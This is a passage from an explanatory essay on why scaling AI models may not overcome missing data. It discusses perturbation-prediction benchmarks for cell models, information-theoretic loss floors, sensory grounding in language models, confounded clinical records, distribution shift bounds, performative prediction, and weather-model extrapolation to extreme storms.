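If missing interventions are the main problem, models trained on large collections of experiments should do better. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a model, LPM. It predicts a measurement from three labels: the perturbation, the cell type and experimental conditions, and the quantity measured. This lets it learn from experiments on genes and drugs that measured different things in different cells.

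LPM beat GEARS, CPA, scGPT, Geneformer and several other methods in every setting tested. The listed baselines include one that predicts no change but not one that predicts the average response. LPM also learned from experiments in other cell types, while GEARS and some of the other methods used only data from the cell type being tested. Miladinovic and colleagues say that the extra data had not helped those methods.

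LPM also can't make predictions for a perturbation or cell type that is absent from its training data, unless someone supplies a representation of it. Its task resembles filling in missing entries in a table whose rows and columns all appear in the training data. This is still useful, because nobody has tested every known drug in every known cell type.

The researchers used LPM to look for drugs that might raise the activity of *PKD1*, a gene linked to an inherited kidney disease. Simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, was among the top predictions. In medical records, patients with the disease who had taken simvastatin for at least a year had a 26% lower risk of kidney failure over ten years than patients who had taken none of the statins LPM predicted would raise the gene's activity. But these records are passive data, and the researchers warn that unrecorded differences between patients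 could explain the result.

Experiments in other cells often predict a perturbation's effects better than a complex model does. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) tested models on K562 cells after training them on three other cell lines. The average of the measured perturbation effects in the training lines correlated best with the results, with a correlation of at least 0.7 for 59% of the perturbations. The paper's own deep-learning model, AdaPert, had an average correlation of 0.460, compared with 0.515 for a linear model that used a language model's representations of genes.

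Text may help here because descriptions of genes summarise decades of experiments. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) also found that text-based gene representations were competitive on some measures of perturbation response. No model in the benchmark was best at every task, and the rankings changed with the choice of score.

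Other comparisons from 2026 are also mixed. *scArchon* (Radig, Droit and colleagues, 2026) tested nine deep-learning methods on six datasets and found that performance varied widely. In *VCBench* (2026), predictions for gene pairs improved overall when the training data contained more of the genes involved, but the models could still miss many of the genes that a perturbation affected. *PerturbDiff* (2026) and *SCALE* (2026) report gains over STATE, another deep-learning model, but beating one complex model does not by itself show that a method beats a simple baseline.

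### Missing data, the wrong objective or noise?

The poor results in 2025 might come from how developers train cell models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, point out that most of a cell's gene expression stays the same after a perturbation. A model trained to reproduce the whole cell can therefore do well while ignoring the small part that changes.

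One test used a linear probe to identify the perturbation from a cell's representation. The probe did worse on representations from UCE, scFoundation and Geneformer than on a simple linear compression of the original measurements. The models had made information in the data harder for a linear probe to extract, though a more powerful probe might still have recovered it.

Jiang and colleagues' own model, PerturbedVAE, splits its representation into a background part and a part that responds to perturbations. Training pushes the background parts of perturbed and control cells to match, so the responding part has to account for what changed. They report the best results on a widely used benchmark, with large gains on unseen gene pairs. These results support their diagnosis, but because PerturbedVAE also learns from perturbation experiments, they do not show that a better objective could extract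 the effects of interventions from passive data.

*Masked BERT-like Pretraining of Single-cell Foundation Models Does Not Improve Virtual Cells* (2025), a study by the biotechnology company Turbine, reports that training models to fill in hidden values in data from undisturbed cells did not improve virtual cells. The result fits both explanations, since the training objective ignores perturbations and the data contain none.

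Missing interventions can't be the only explanation, because simple methods also do well on tasks that involve no intervention. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) found that linear methods matched or nearly matched the best results in identifying cell types and infected cells. The linear methods also outperformed foundation models on cell types and species absent from the training data.

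Souza and Mehta suggest that RNA counts are less informative than the protein sequences on which similar models have succeeded. A protein's sequence contains almost all the information needed to determine its shape. RNA counts are noisy, and a cell's identity also depends on signals and surroundings that the counts do not fully record. They also suggest that the tests may be too easy to show the advantage of a complex model. If so, the results are weak evidence about whether foundation models have learned something deeper.

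Even complete interventional data do not guarantee good predictions. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes, perturbed every gene, and trained a combination of scGPT and STATE on 8,192 cells for each perturbation. The model learned to tell the perturbations apart, scoring 0.962 out of 1 on whether its predictions were closer to the result of the correct perturbation than to those of others. But it predicted expression levels badly, with an error across all genes of 0.855, compared with 0.606 for the average response.

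The evidence points to several causes. The strongest evidence for missing interventions comes from tests that kept the same simple linear model and changed only the source of its representations. Representations learned from experiments helped much more than those learned from passive data. A better training objective can help a model use experimental data, and better metrics make it easier to tell whether it has.

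### How much do more experiments help?

*AmbiModBench* (2026) measured how predictions for RPE1 cells improve as a model is trained on more perturbations. It used kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts the response to a perturbation from the responses to similar ones. With 10% of the training perturbations, the method beat predicting the average response by only 0.01 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gain rose to 1.33 points with 25% of the perturbations and to 2.38 points with the largest training set.

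The gains slowed as the training set grew. They also depended on how well the training set covered the genes in the test, so sets with the same number of perturbations could give different gains. Another experiment on a gene similar to those already in the training set may therefore add less than one on an unfamiliar gene.

A better model can partly make up for missing experiments. *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN* (2026) tested the model GrnPFN on pairs of genes and pairs of drugs, with 15%, 25% or 40% of the pairs already measured. The table shows how far GrnPFN outscored kernel ridge regression. A gene pair is "new" if neither gene had appeared in a measured pair, though the model had data on each gene alone.

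| Share of pairs measured | Lead on new pairs | Lead on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.091 | 0.069 |
| 25% | 0.064 | 0.034 |
| 40% | 0.042 | 0.017 |

GrnPFN helped most when data were scarce, and its lead shrank as more pairs were measured. With 40% of pairs measured, the lead was no longer clearly different from zero after accounting for pairs that share a gene or drug. This is encouraging for learned models because the benefit came where experiments were missing. But GrnPFN still relied on measurements of each gene or drug on its own.

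LPM's accuracy also improved significantly with more datasets and with more perturbations in a single cell type. Increasing model size has had less consistent effects. In *PerturbDiff*, neither more parameters nor more training compute steadily improved results. *Learning Perturbation-Specific Representations through Conditional Energy Prior for Cellular Response Prediction* (2026) varied the width of its model's internal representation and generally got the best results with widths between 256 and 1,024. Greater widths did not reliably help. These models are small compared with leading language models, so the tests can't rule out a benefit at much larger sizes.

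### Two hundred million pairs

Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which gives

20,000 × 19,999 / 2 = 199,990,000

possible pairs. The 124 pairs in the K562 experiment are about one in 1.6 million of these. Measuring every pair once, with 100 cells each, would take 20 billion cells, about 200 times as many as the public databases hold. Repeating this in 100 cell types would take 2 trillion.

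Drug combinations also vary by dose. The collection that Miladinovic and colleagues used for their kidney study includes 5,310 chemical perturbations, which form about 14 million possible pairs. Three doses of each drug would raise that to about 127 million combinations in a single cell type. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* describes experiments on combinations as still prohibitively expensive and hard to scale.

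Most of these experiments may be unnecessary. The additive baseline needs only the 20,000 single-gene experiments, and about 96% of the responses in the K562 pairs did not detectably depart from it. That share may not hold for other pairs, because the researchers chose genes involved in cell growth and division. If interactions are similarly rare elsewhere, the most valuable model would predict which pairs will depart from the additive baseline, so that laboratories could test those first. None of the seven models in the 2025 comparison could do this better than a baseline that predicts no change.

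## What can a model not know because nothing measured it?

If a model's input carries no information about a variable, the model can only guess at it, however large the model is. This may explain some of what the cell models missed, since RNA counts do not fully record a cell's surroundings or the signals it receives. But most variables leave some trace in the input. A language model trained only on text can learn a good deal about how things look and feel, because people write about it. Scale can help a model find and combine such traces, so a missing sensor sets a firm limit only on what cannot be inferred from the rest of the input.

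### The lowest possible error

Suppose a model sees an input X and assigns each possible outcome a probability q, while the true probability given X is p. Its average loss, in bits, is

average loss = H(Y | X) + D

The first term, H(Y | X), is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty about Y that remains when X is known. It equals the average of −log₂ p. D is the average of log₂ p − log₂ q. This average is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Training, more data and more parameters can reduce only D.

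Adding a sensor S lowers this floor:

H(Y | X, S) = H(Y | X) − I(Y; S | X)

The conditional mutual information I(Y; S | X) is the information S gives about Y beyond what X already gives. It is never negative, so an extra input cannot make an ideal predictor worse. But real models can get worse with an extra input, as Xun's models did when given passive records.

Further processing of X does not lower the floor. For any calculation f,

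H(Y | f(X)) ≥ H(Y | X)

A predictor that starts from f(X) cannot beat the best predictor that starts from X, because anyone who has X can calculate f(X). This is a form of the data-processing inequality. The calculation f could be a very large network or a day of written reasoning, and either can still help a real model by reducing D. Looking something up or ordering a laboratory test is different because it adds a new input.

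### Two diseases, two drugs and one missing test

The two diseases that look the same in a hospital's records make a good example. Suppose they are equally common, and let S be 0 for one and 1 for the other. There are also two drugs, X = 0 and X = 1, and each cures only the disease with the same number. Let Y = 1 if the patient stays ill. Then

Y = X XOR S

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The doctors cannot tell the diseases apart, so their choice of drug does not depend on S.

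A model that is given the drug but not the disease can do no better than assign each outcome a probability of 1/2. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as with no input at all, and neither a larger model nor more records can lower it. If the hospital starts running the missing test, the lowest possible loss drops to 0.

If doctors give each drug to half of the patients with each disease, half of the patients with each disease recover, so the test result S alone has no correlation with recovery Y. A hospital that chose new tests by their correlation with recovery would therefore reject the one test that, combined with the drug given, fully predicts who will recover.

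Now suppose that one disease usually causes a rash, and that a note about the rash matches S 90% of the time. The note is a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded one. The lowest possible loss becomes

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

A second proxy that is also right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the first, lowers the remaining uncertainty further. The two proxies agree in 82% of cases and are then right 98.8% of the time, which leaves 0.095 bits. In the other 18% they disagree and their evidence cancels out, which leaves a full bit. The average is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.26 bits.

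| Independent proxies, each right 90% of the time | Lowest possible loss, in bits | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 99.1% |

The second proxy reduces the loss without improving the accuracy, because the model still has to guess when the proxies disagree. But the disagreements show which predictions are unreliable, so the hospital could run the expensive test on only the 18% of patients whose proxies conflict.

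The main objection to the argument that missing sensors limit scaling is that a model can combine proxies, even very weak ones. A proxy that is right 51% of the time provides only about 0.0003 bits of information, but a majority vote among roughly 4,100 of them would identify the disease about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. A large model trained on many records might detect patterns too faint for people to notice, so scale can sometimes close a gap left by a missing sensor.

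Whether the proxies are independent matters more than how many there are. If a nurse looks at the rash once and ten later entries copy the nurse's note, the loss stays at 0.47 bits. By the data-processing inequality, the entries together cannot contain more information about the disease than the nurse's observation.

### What text contains about the senses

For a language model, text is a huge collection of proxies for what people see, hear and touch. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this information reaches the model by comparing GPT-3.5, which learned from text, with GPT-4, which also learned from images. Both models rated 4,442 words on 18 scales, with the same instructions as human raters. Seven scales were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly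 people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they use different parts of the body.

The median correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the seven non-sensory scales, but fell to 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4 on the sensory and motor scales.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the published version, added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. It also tested whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as another person does. The table gives the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed less well than another person did.

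| Model | Learned from | Non-sensory scales, out of 7 | Sensory scales, out of 6 | Motor scales, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The contrast between the types of scale is clear, but the title overstates how well text-only models do on the non-sensory ones, since PaLM reached the human level on only two of seven.

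GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales related to vision. In the 2023 version, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a word is to imagine, and from 0.27 to 0.76 for the visual scale. In the published version, a scale's association with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Xu and colleagues interpret this cautiously because the companies disclosed little about how they trained the models.

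A jump like GPT-4's may come partly from scale or better training, not only from images. In *The Grounding Gap*, sensory ratings also improved sharply with size in the Qwen3 models, which learned only from text.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially weak results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements in writing, or understanding movement may depend more on direct experience than understanding colour does. More text should help if descriptions are merely rare, but not if people cannot put the relevant information into words at all.

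Blind people are a partial comparison, since they also learn about colour mainly from language. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. But *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which blind participants had much more difficulty than sighted ones sorting animals by colour. Language apparently conveys some facts about colour better than others.

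### Does adding images help?

Yang and colleagues tested 30 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. The questions included which fruit has the roughest skin and which way the opening of a 7 faces after someone rotates it. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the 1,400 questions correctly, compared with 86% for a group of graduate students.

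Each of four pairs consisted of a text-only model and a version that its developers had further trained on images. The version with vision scored higher in all four pairs, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. This is much less than one would expect if missing images were the main problem.

More surprisingly, the models did best on the senses for which they had no sensor. The text-only model Qwen-Max correctly answered 87.9% of the questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, almost the same as the human score of 88%. It answered only 61.1% of the visual questions correctly, against 85.2% for people, but this was still the highest visual score of any model, including those trained on images.

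The models probably scored poorly on the visual questions because many required them to imagine rotating, folding or moving something, while many of the other questions asked for facts that people often write down, such as that pineapples are rough. Yang and colleagues also attribute this to spatial reasoning. A model might therefore fail the visual questions even though it has the relevant facts. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 58% to 79% but did not significantly improve the scores of Qwen2 models.

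These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of images, because adding captioned pictures also changes the text a model is trained on. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters unless grounded and ungrounded models differ measurably. To attribute a difference to grounding, the two models need to be trained on the same text.

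In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, the largest using 3 billion parameters per token. Both models in a pair trained on the same web pages, books and captions in the same order. One also received the captions' images, while the other received blank placeholders of the same length.

The two versions' losses differed by at most 0.13% on text that had no images. On text that accompanied images, the blank version's loss was higher, and the gap grew with compute, from 3.35% at the smallest budget to 8.09% at the largest, which was about 24 times the smallest budget.

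Both results fit the formula. An image contains information about its caption, so it lowers the floor for predicting that caption. Larger models came closer to this lower floor, so lacking the images hurt caption prediction more as the models grew. For ordinary text, both versions have the same input and therefore the same floor.

Training with images can still improve how a model processes a written description. Wu, Wu and colleagues tested all the models on spatial problems written entirely in words. At the largest size, the version trained with images scored 44.25% and the blank version scored 39.87%. The benefit was most consistent for locating objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks.

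Scale had a much larger effect than images, at least over this range. The blank versions improved by almost 25 points from the smallest model to the largest, whereas the images added only 4.4 points. The benefit of images also varied irregularly with size and was only about 1.2 points for the two models just below the largest. The researchers did not show that the differences would recur in training runs from other random starts.

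### Bringing out what a model has already learned

Some apparent sensory gaps shrink without a new sensor. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing the scene. Each model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal states over that text.

The word "see" in the prompt made these states more similar to an image model's and less similar to an audio model's, as measured by shared neighbours. "Hear" had the opposite effect. With the matching prompt ("see" for the image model, "hear" for the audio model), larger models were more similar to the image and audio models.

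One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried-rice dish. With a neutral prompt, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. When prompted to imagine seeing the dish, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other foods. Removing sensory words from such continuations reduced the similarity. Adding random visual words to captions also reduced it, so the details had to fit the scene.

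Adding the word "see" to the prompt changed which parts of its existing knowledge the model used, but by the data-processing inequality, it could not add information about a picture the model never received. The practical benefit was small. When Qwen3-14B answered questions about pictures from captions alone, telling it to imagine seeing them raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly people experience words through their senses and movements. They then compared the distances between 1,572 words in the model's ratings with the distances in human ratings. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.192 to 0.724.

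Before this training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings on the visual scale correlated at −0.08 with human ratings, even though the model accepts images. A visual sensor evidently does not guarantee that a model will use visual knowledge in a rating task.

Human ratings are proxies for a sensor, because people base them on what they have seen and touched. But the ratings probably did not supply most of the missing information here. The researchers trained the model on one set of words and tested it on another, and a rating for "lemon" alone provides little information about "drum". To rate the new words well, the model had to use what it had already learned about them. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English correlation to 0.577, and training on sensory ratings alone improved the ratings for movement.

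The form of the training also mattered, since the model's ratings hardly improved when Wu, Conde and colleagues presented sensory information as questions and answers. This fits the earlier finding that models often represent a distinction but use it only in some tasks. A model's weak sensory ratings are therefore poor evidence that text lacks the information.

Taste improved less than most other scales, from 0.36 to 0.56. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which most words scored close to zero for taste, so the model had little variation to learn from.

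### Different patients or different care?

Medical records pose a harder problem, because the decision to measure something is itself informative. A laboratory value exists only if a doctor ordered the test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for most common tests, the presence and timing of an order predict three-year survival regardless of the result. A model can use the order as a proxy for the doctor's suspicion. This improves its predictions, but its representation then mixes the patient's physiology with the hospital's practices.

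Shahin and colleagues proved that records from a single hospital cannot separate the two if doctors' decisions to test depend on the quantity being tested. For example, doctors often test lactate, a substance in the blood, when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records don't show what the untested patients' values would have been. In a small example, two assumptions about those values fit the same records, but the lactate values and test orders together give 0.247 bits of information about the outcome under one assumption and 0.556 bits under the other.

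A common workaround is to enter −1 where there is no result. The −1s mark exactly which patients had no test, so an analysis of "lactate values" will also reflect doctors' decisions about whom to test.

Comparing hospitals looks like a better approach, since biology should be the same everywhere while practice varies. Shahin and colleagues call this assumption biological invariance:

P(outcome | physiology, hospital) = P(outcome | physiology)

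Records alone generally cannot establish whether two patients in the same physical state have the same chance of dying wherever they receive treatment.

Their example has two hospitals, A and B, and a model that flags patients who may have sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 67.6% die at A and 77.3% at B. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
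| Patients with sepsis at A and B | 30% and 70% | 34% and 66% |
| Errors in the model's flag | 10% | None |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis at A and B | 80% and 80% | 67.6% and 77.3% |
| Deaths among other patients at A and B | 20% and 20% | 22.7% and 32.4% |

If the patients differ, the gap arises because the flag is sometimes wrong. At A, only 79.4% of flagged patients have sepsis, compared with 95.5% at B, where sepsis is more common. At both, 80% of flagged patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it. The death rate among flagged patients is then 0.794 × 80% + 0.206 × 20% = 67.6% at A, and the same calculation gives 77.3% at B. If care differs instead, the flag is always right and patients with sepsis die more often at B.

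Moving a patient with sepsis from A to B would make no difference under the first explanation and would raise the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points under the second. About 340 flagged patients per hospital are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Data from millions more would make the estimate of the gap precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

A larger model does not resolve this either. It might find more traces of sepsis in the records and make fewer errors, but someone would still need to know how many errors remain. The "different care" explanation assumes that none do, and the records are fully consistent with that assumption.

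The proof assumes that the patient's true physiology is hidden and that it affects the model's representation in the same way at every hospital, though hospitals may differ in their patients and care. It also assumes that ordering a test does not itself affect the outcome. This last assumption often fails in practice, because a test result can lead to treatment that saves the patient, and the problem then takes a different form.

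With only two physiological states, such as sepsis and no sepsis, the ambiguity in the example arises if and only if physiology affects the outcome, the hospitals have different proportions of sick patients, and the representation does not identify sick patients perfectly. With more states, it arises for almost all possible values of the probabilities. Equal death rates among flagged patients would not prove that the biology is the same across hospitals, because differences in care could cancel out differences in biology, although they are unlikely to do so exactly.

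Extra measurements can settle the question. The simplest is an accurate sepsis test run on every patient at both hospitals. It would show whether 30% or 34% of the patients at A have sepsis, and whether patients with sepsis die at the same rate at both hospitals. A smaller study checking the model's flags against confirmed diagnoses would also help. In this example, equal biology fits the data only if the flag is wrong 10% of the time, so a clearly different error rate would be evidence against equal biology.

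Two imperfect tests can also be enough if both hospitals run them on every patient. There are six unknowns: the share of patients with sepsis at each hospital, and for each test, how often it misses sepsis and how often it gives a false alarm. The two tests have four possible combinations of results, which provide three independent frequencies per hospital, or six in total. These determine the six unknowns if the hospitals have different shares of sepsis and each test is better than chance. The death rates for patients with and without sepsis at each hospital then follow from the records.

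This method requires each test to have the same error rates at both hospitals. Among patients with the same true condition, the tests' errors must also be independent of each other and of the outcome. As with the rash, a second measurement that repeats the first one's mistakes would add nothing. The hospital records cannot confirm these assumptions, but laboratory studies of how the tests work can provide evidence for them.

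## What happens when the world changes after training?

How well a model performs after the world changes depends on what changed. If familiar cases only become more common, more data from before the change can help. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, or a new mechanism appears, the model usually needs data from after the change or knowledge of what caused it. In recent tests, AI weather models have forecast record heat better than a leading physics-based ensemble, but one model failed on storms stronger than any in its training data.

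### Three kinds of change

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The table lists three kinds.

| Change | Hospital example | Does more data from before the change help? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs in new proportions | The hospital opens a ward for patients over 90 | Yes, if the old records include such patients |
| Same inputs, new relation to the outcome | A new treatment cures an infection that used to be deadly | Only if the old records cover similar changes |
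| A new mechanism | A new virus arrives | Only as far as the virus resembles known ones |

Suppose 2% of the patients in a model's training records are over 90, and the model makes errors on 30% of them but on only 5% of everyone else. Its overall error is 5.5%. If patients over 90 become 60% of the total, the error rises to 20%, although the model and the diseases are the same. Suppose that training on much more data with the old mix of patients then halves the error for patients over 90. The error on the new mix falls from 20% to 11%, while the error on the old mix falls only from 5.5% to 5.2%. Scale can therefore make a model much more robust to this kind of shift without much change in its average loss on the old mix.

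More old data do not help in the same way when the relation changes. A million more records from before the new treatment would make a model more certain that the infection is deadly. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound on the error in a new regime, with separate terms for changed proportions ("covariate shift") and a changed relation ("posterior drift"). Another term, for learning from a limited sample, shrinks with the square root of the number of old examples, but the two shift terms do not depend on that number. The bound covers the worst case, and a model that has learned the right answer for every type of patient loses nothing when only the proportions change.

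### A bound on the error in a new regime

The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the classifier's error in the old regime, and the target error is its error in the new one. The divergence d measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two classifiers the learner could have chosen disagree at one rate on old inputs and possibly another on new ones, and ½d is the largest difference between these rates over all pairs. The term λ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single available classifier can achieve.

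To prove the bound, let h be the trained classifier and h* the one with the smallest combined error across the two regimes. In the new regime, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in the new regime than in the old one, and in the old regime they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So the error of h in the new regime is at most its error in the old regime, plus ½d, plus the errors of h* in both regimes, which add up to λ.

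For example, if the source error is 5%, ½d is 8% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 17%. A researcher can estimate the source error from old records. Estimating d requires only inputs from the new regime, not their outcomes. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in that estimate, which shrinks as the sample of inputs grows.

Unlike d, λ depends on outcomes in the new regime. Suppose a rash has always meant disease 1 and no rash has always meant disease 2. After a change, the rule either still holds or has reversed. The proportion of patients with a rash stays the same in both cases, so d is 0 and the unlabelled data are identical. If the rule holds, λ is 0. If it has reversed, every classifier is wrong about each patient in exactly one of the two regimes, so λ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Only confirmed diagnoses from after the change can distinguish the two cases.

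Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no method of using unlabelled data solves this problem in general. In one of their examples, the inputs are alternating old and new points on a line. All the old points have the label 0, and all the new points have the label 1. The learner can choose any classifier that assigns 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. With 1,000 points of each kind, the old and new inputs are so evenly mixed that ½d is at most 0.001, and no point has changed its label. But λ is 0.999, and a classifier that is perfect on the old data can be wrong on all the new data.

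The bound also suggests why a larger model may or may not cope better. A larger set of available classifiers can include one that works in both regimes, which lowers λ, but it also includes more pairs that might disagree more often in one regime than in the other, which can raise d. If the relation has reversed, λ stays at 1 however large the set is. The true error can be far below the bound, so the bound limits what anyone can guarantee but doesn't predict what a model will do.

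### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Sometimes a prediction or policy causes the shift. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relations estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. For instance, firms might hire more workers when prices rise unexpectedly. If a government raised prices every year to exploit this, firms would come to expect the increases and the extra hiring might stop.

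Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to work by the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that deploying a model is itself a causal intervention, so records from before deployment may not show its effect.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that slows the fastest route by recommending it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 14, and each takes one more minute for every 50 cars on it. Before the app exists, 400 drivers use A, which takes 18 minutes, and 600 use B, which takes 26. The app learns from records of these trips that A is 8 minutes faster. For every minute of advantage it reports, 25 drivers switch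 from B to A.

| Advantage of A that the app reports | Drivers on A | Time on A | Time on B | True advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 18 | 26 | 8 |
| 8 minutes | 600 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 500 | 20 | 24 | 4 |

When the app reports that A is 8 minutes faster, drivers switch to A and the advantage disappears. If the developers retrain the app each night on that day's traffic, it will report no advantage the next day, drivers will return to B, and A will be 8 minutes faster again. The forecasts will then alternate between 8 minutes and 0 and be wrong every day. More records from before the app would only confirm the 8-minute figure.

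The only accurate forecast is 4 minutes, and finding it requires knowing how drivers respond to forecasts. If their response is known to be linear, two days with different forecasts are enough to work it out. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. But he also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a hospital stops treating patients predicted to die, the predictions may be accurate because they cause the deaths.

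### Does coping with change require a causal model?

Many shifts are interventions, even if nobody intended them. If a hospital starts giving every patient a certain drug, this changes one variable, who gets the drug, but not how the body responds to it. A model that represents the relevant causes can predict the effects. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse, that an agent which performs well under a wide enough range of such shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

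In this setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then changes one or more variables by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting a variable to a fixed value or adding a constant to it. The agent is told what the change was but gets no further training. Its regret is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best possible decision.

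If the agent has no regret after any such change, or any random mixture of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. If the agent has a small regret, we can still recover an approximate model from its decisions, but the errors grow in proportion to the regret and the weakest causal links may be missing.

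The two coins from the discussion of passive data show how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing coin Y correctly. With probability p, someone sets Y to 0, and otherwise someone sets X to 1. Write q for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Y is then 1 with probability (1 − p)q, so the best guess is 1 until this falls below one half, which happens at

p = 1 − 1/(2q)

If X sets Y, then q = 1 and the best guess changes at p = 1/2. If X has no effect on Y, then q = 1/2 and the agent has no reason to prefer 1 even at p = 0. A researcher can raise p gradually, note when the agent changes its guess, and calculate q without seeing the coins. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such mixtures to recover the whole causal model.

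The theorem does not explain how an agent could get a causal model, and Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn one if its training data do not identify it. A model trained on passive records of the two coins therefore can't become robust to these shifts by growing larger. Experiments, assumptions or data gathered under several conditions would have to supply the missing information. Even unlabelled data can sometimes help. If a disease causes a symptom, a change in the disease's prevalence will also change the symptom's prevalence, which would not happen if only the symptom influenced the disease.

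The result also applies only to agents that are robust to a very large set of shifts, and nobody has shown that current models are. An agent that handles fewer kinds of change may need only part of the causal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) takes this as a sign that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect future work could drop this condition. They also note that some shifts, such as a change in which variables exist, are not naturally interventions. A new virus may be such a change, so even a complete causal model of the old diseases might not be enough.

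### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather models let researchers test extrapolation while the underlying laws stay the same. Traditional models solve equations of atmospheric physics, whereas AI models learn from past weather. Most AI models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations and a physical model, and usually use its data from 1979 onwards.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet on data without strong storms. Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all the storms of Category 3 and above. For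 comparison, they trained other copies on the full data and on data with a random quarter deleted but the strong storms kept.

All three versions of the models then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. The models trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data forecast the storms' development fairly well. The models trained without strong tropical storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa. When they started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet all three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather.

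Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference, but removing the quarter with the strong storms caused a failure that did not show up in the average accuracy. The failure therefore came from which data was missing rather than how much.

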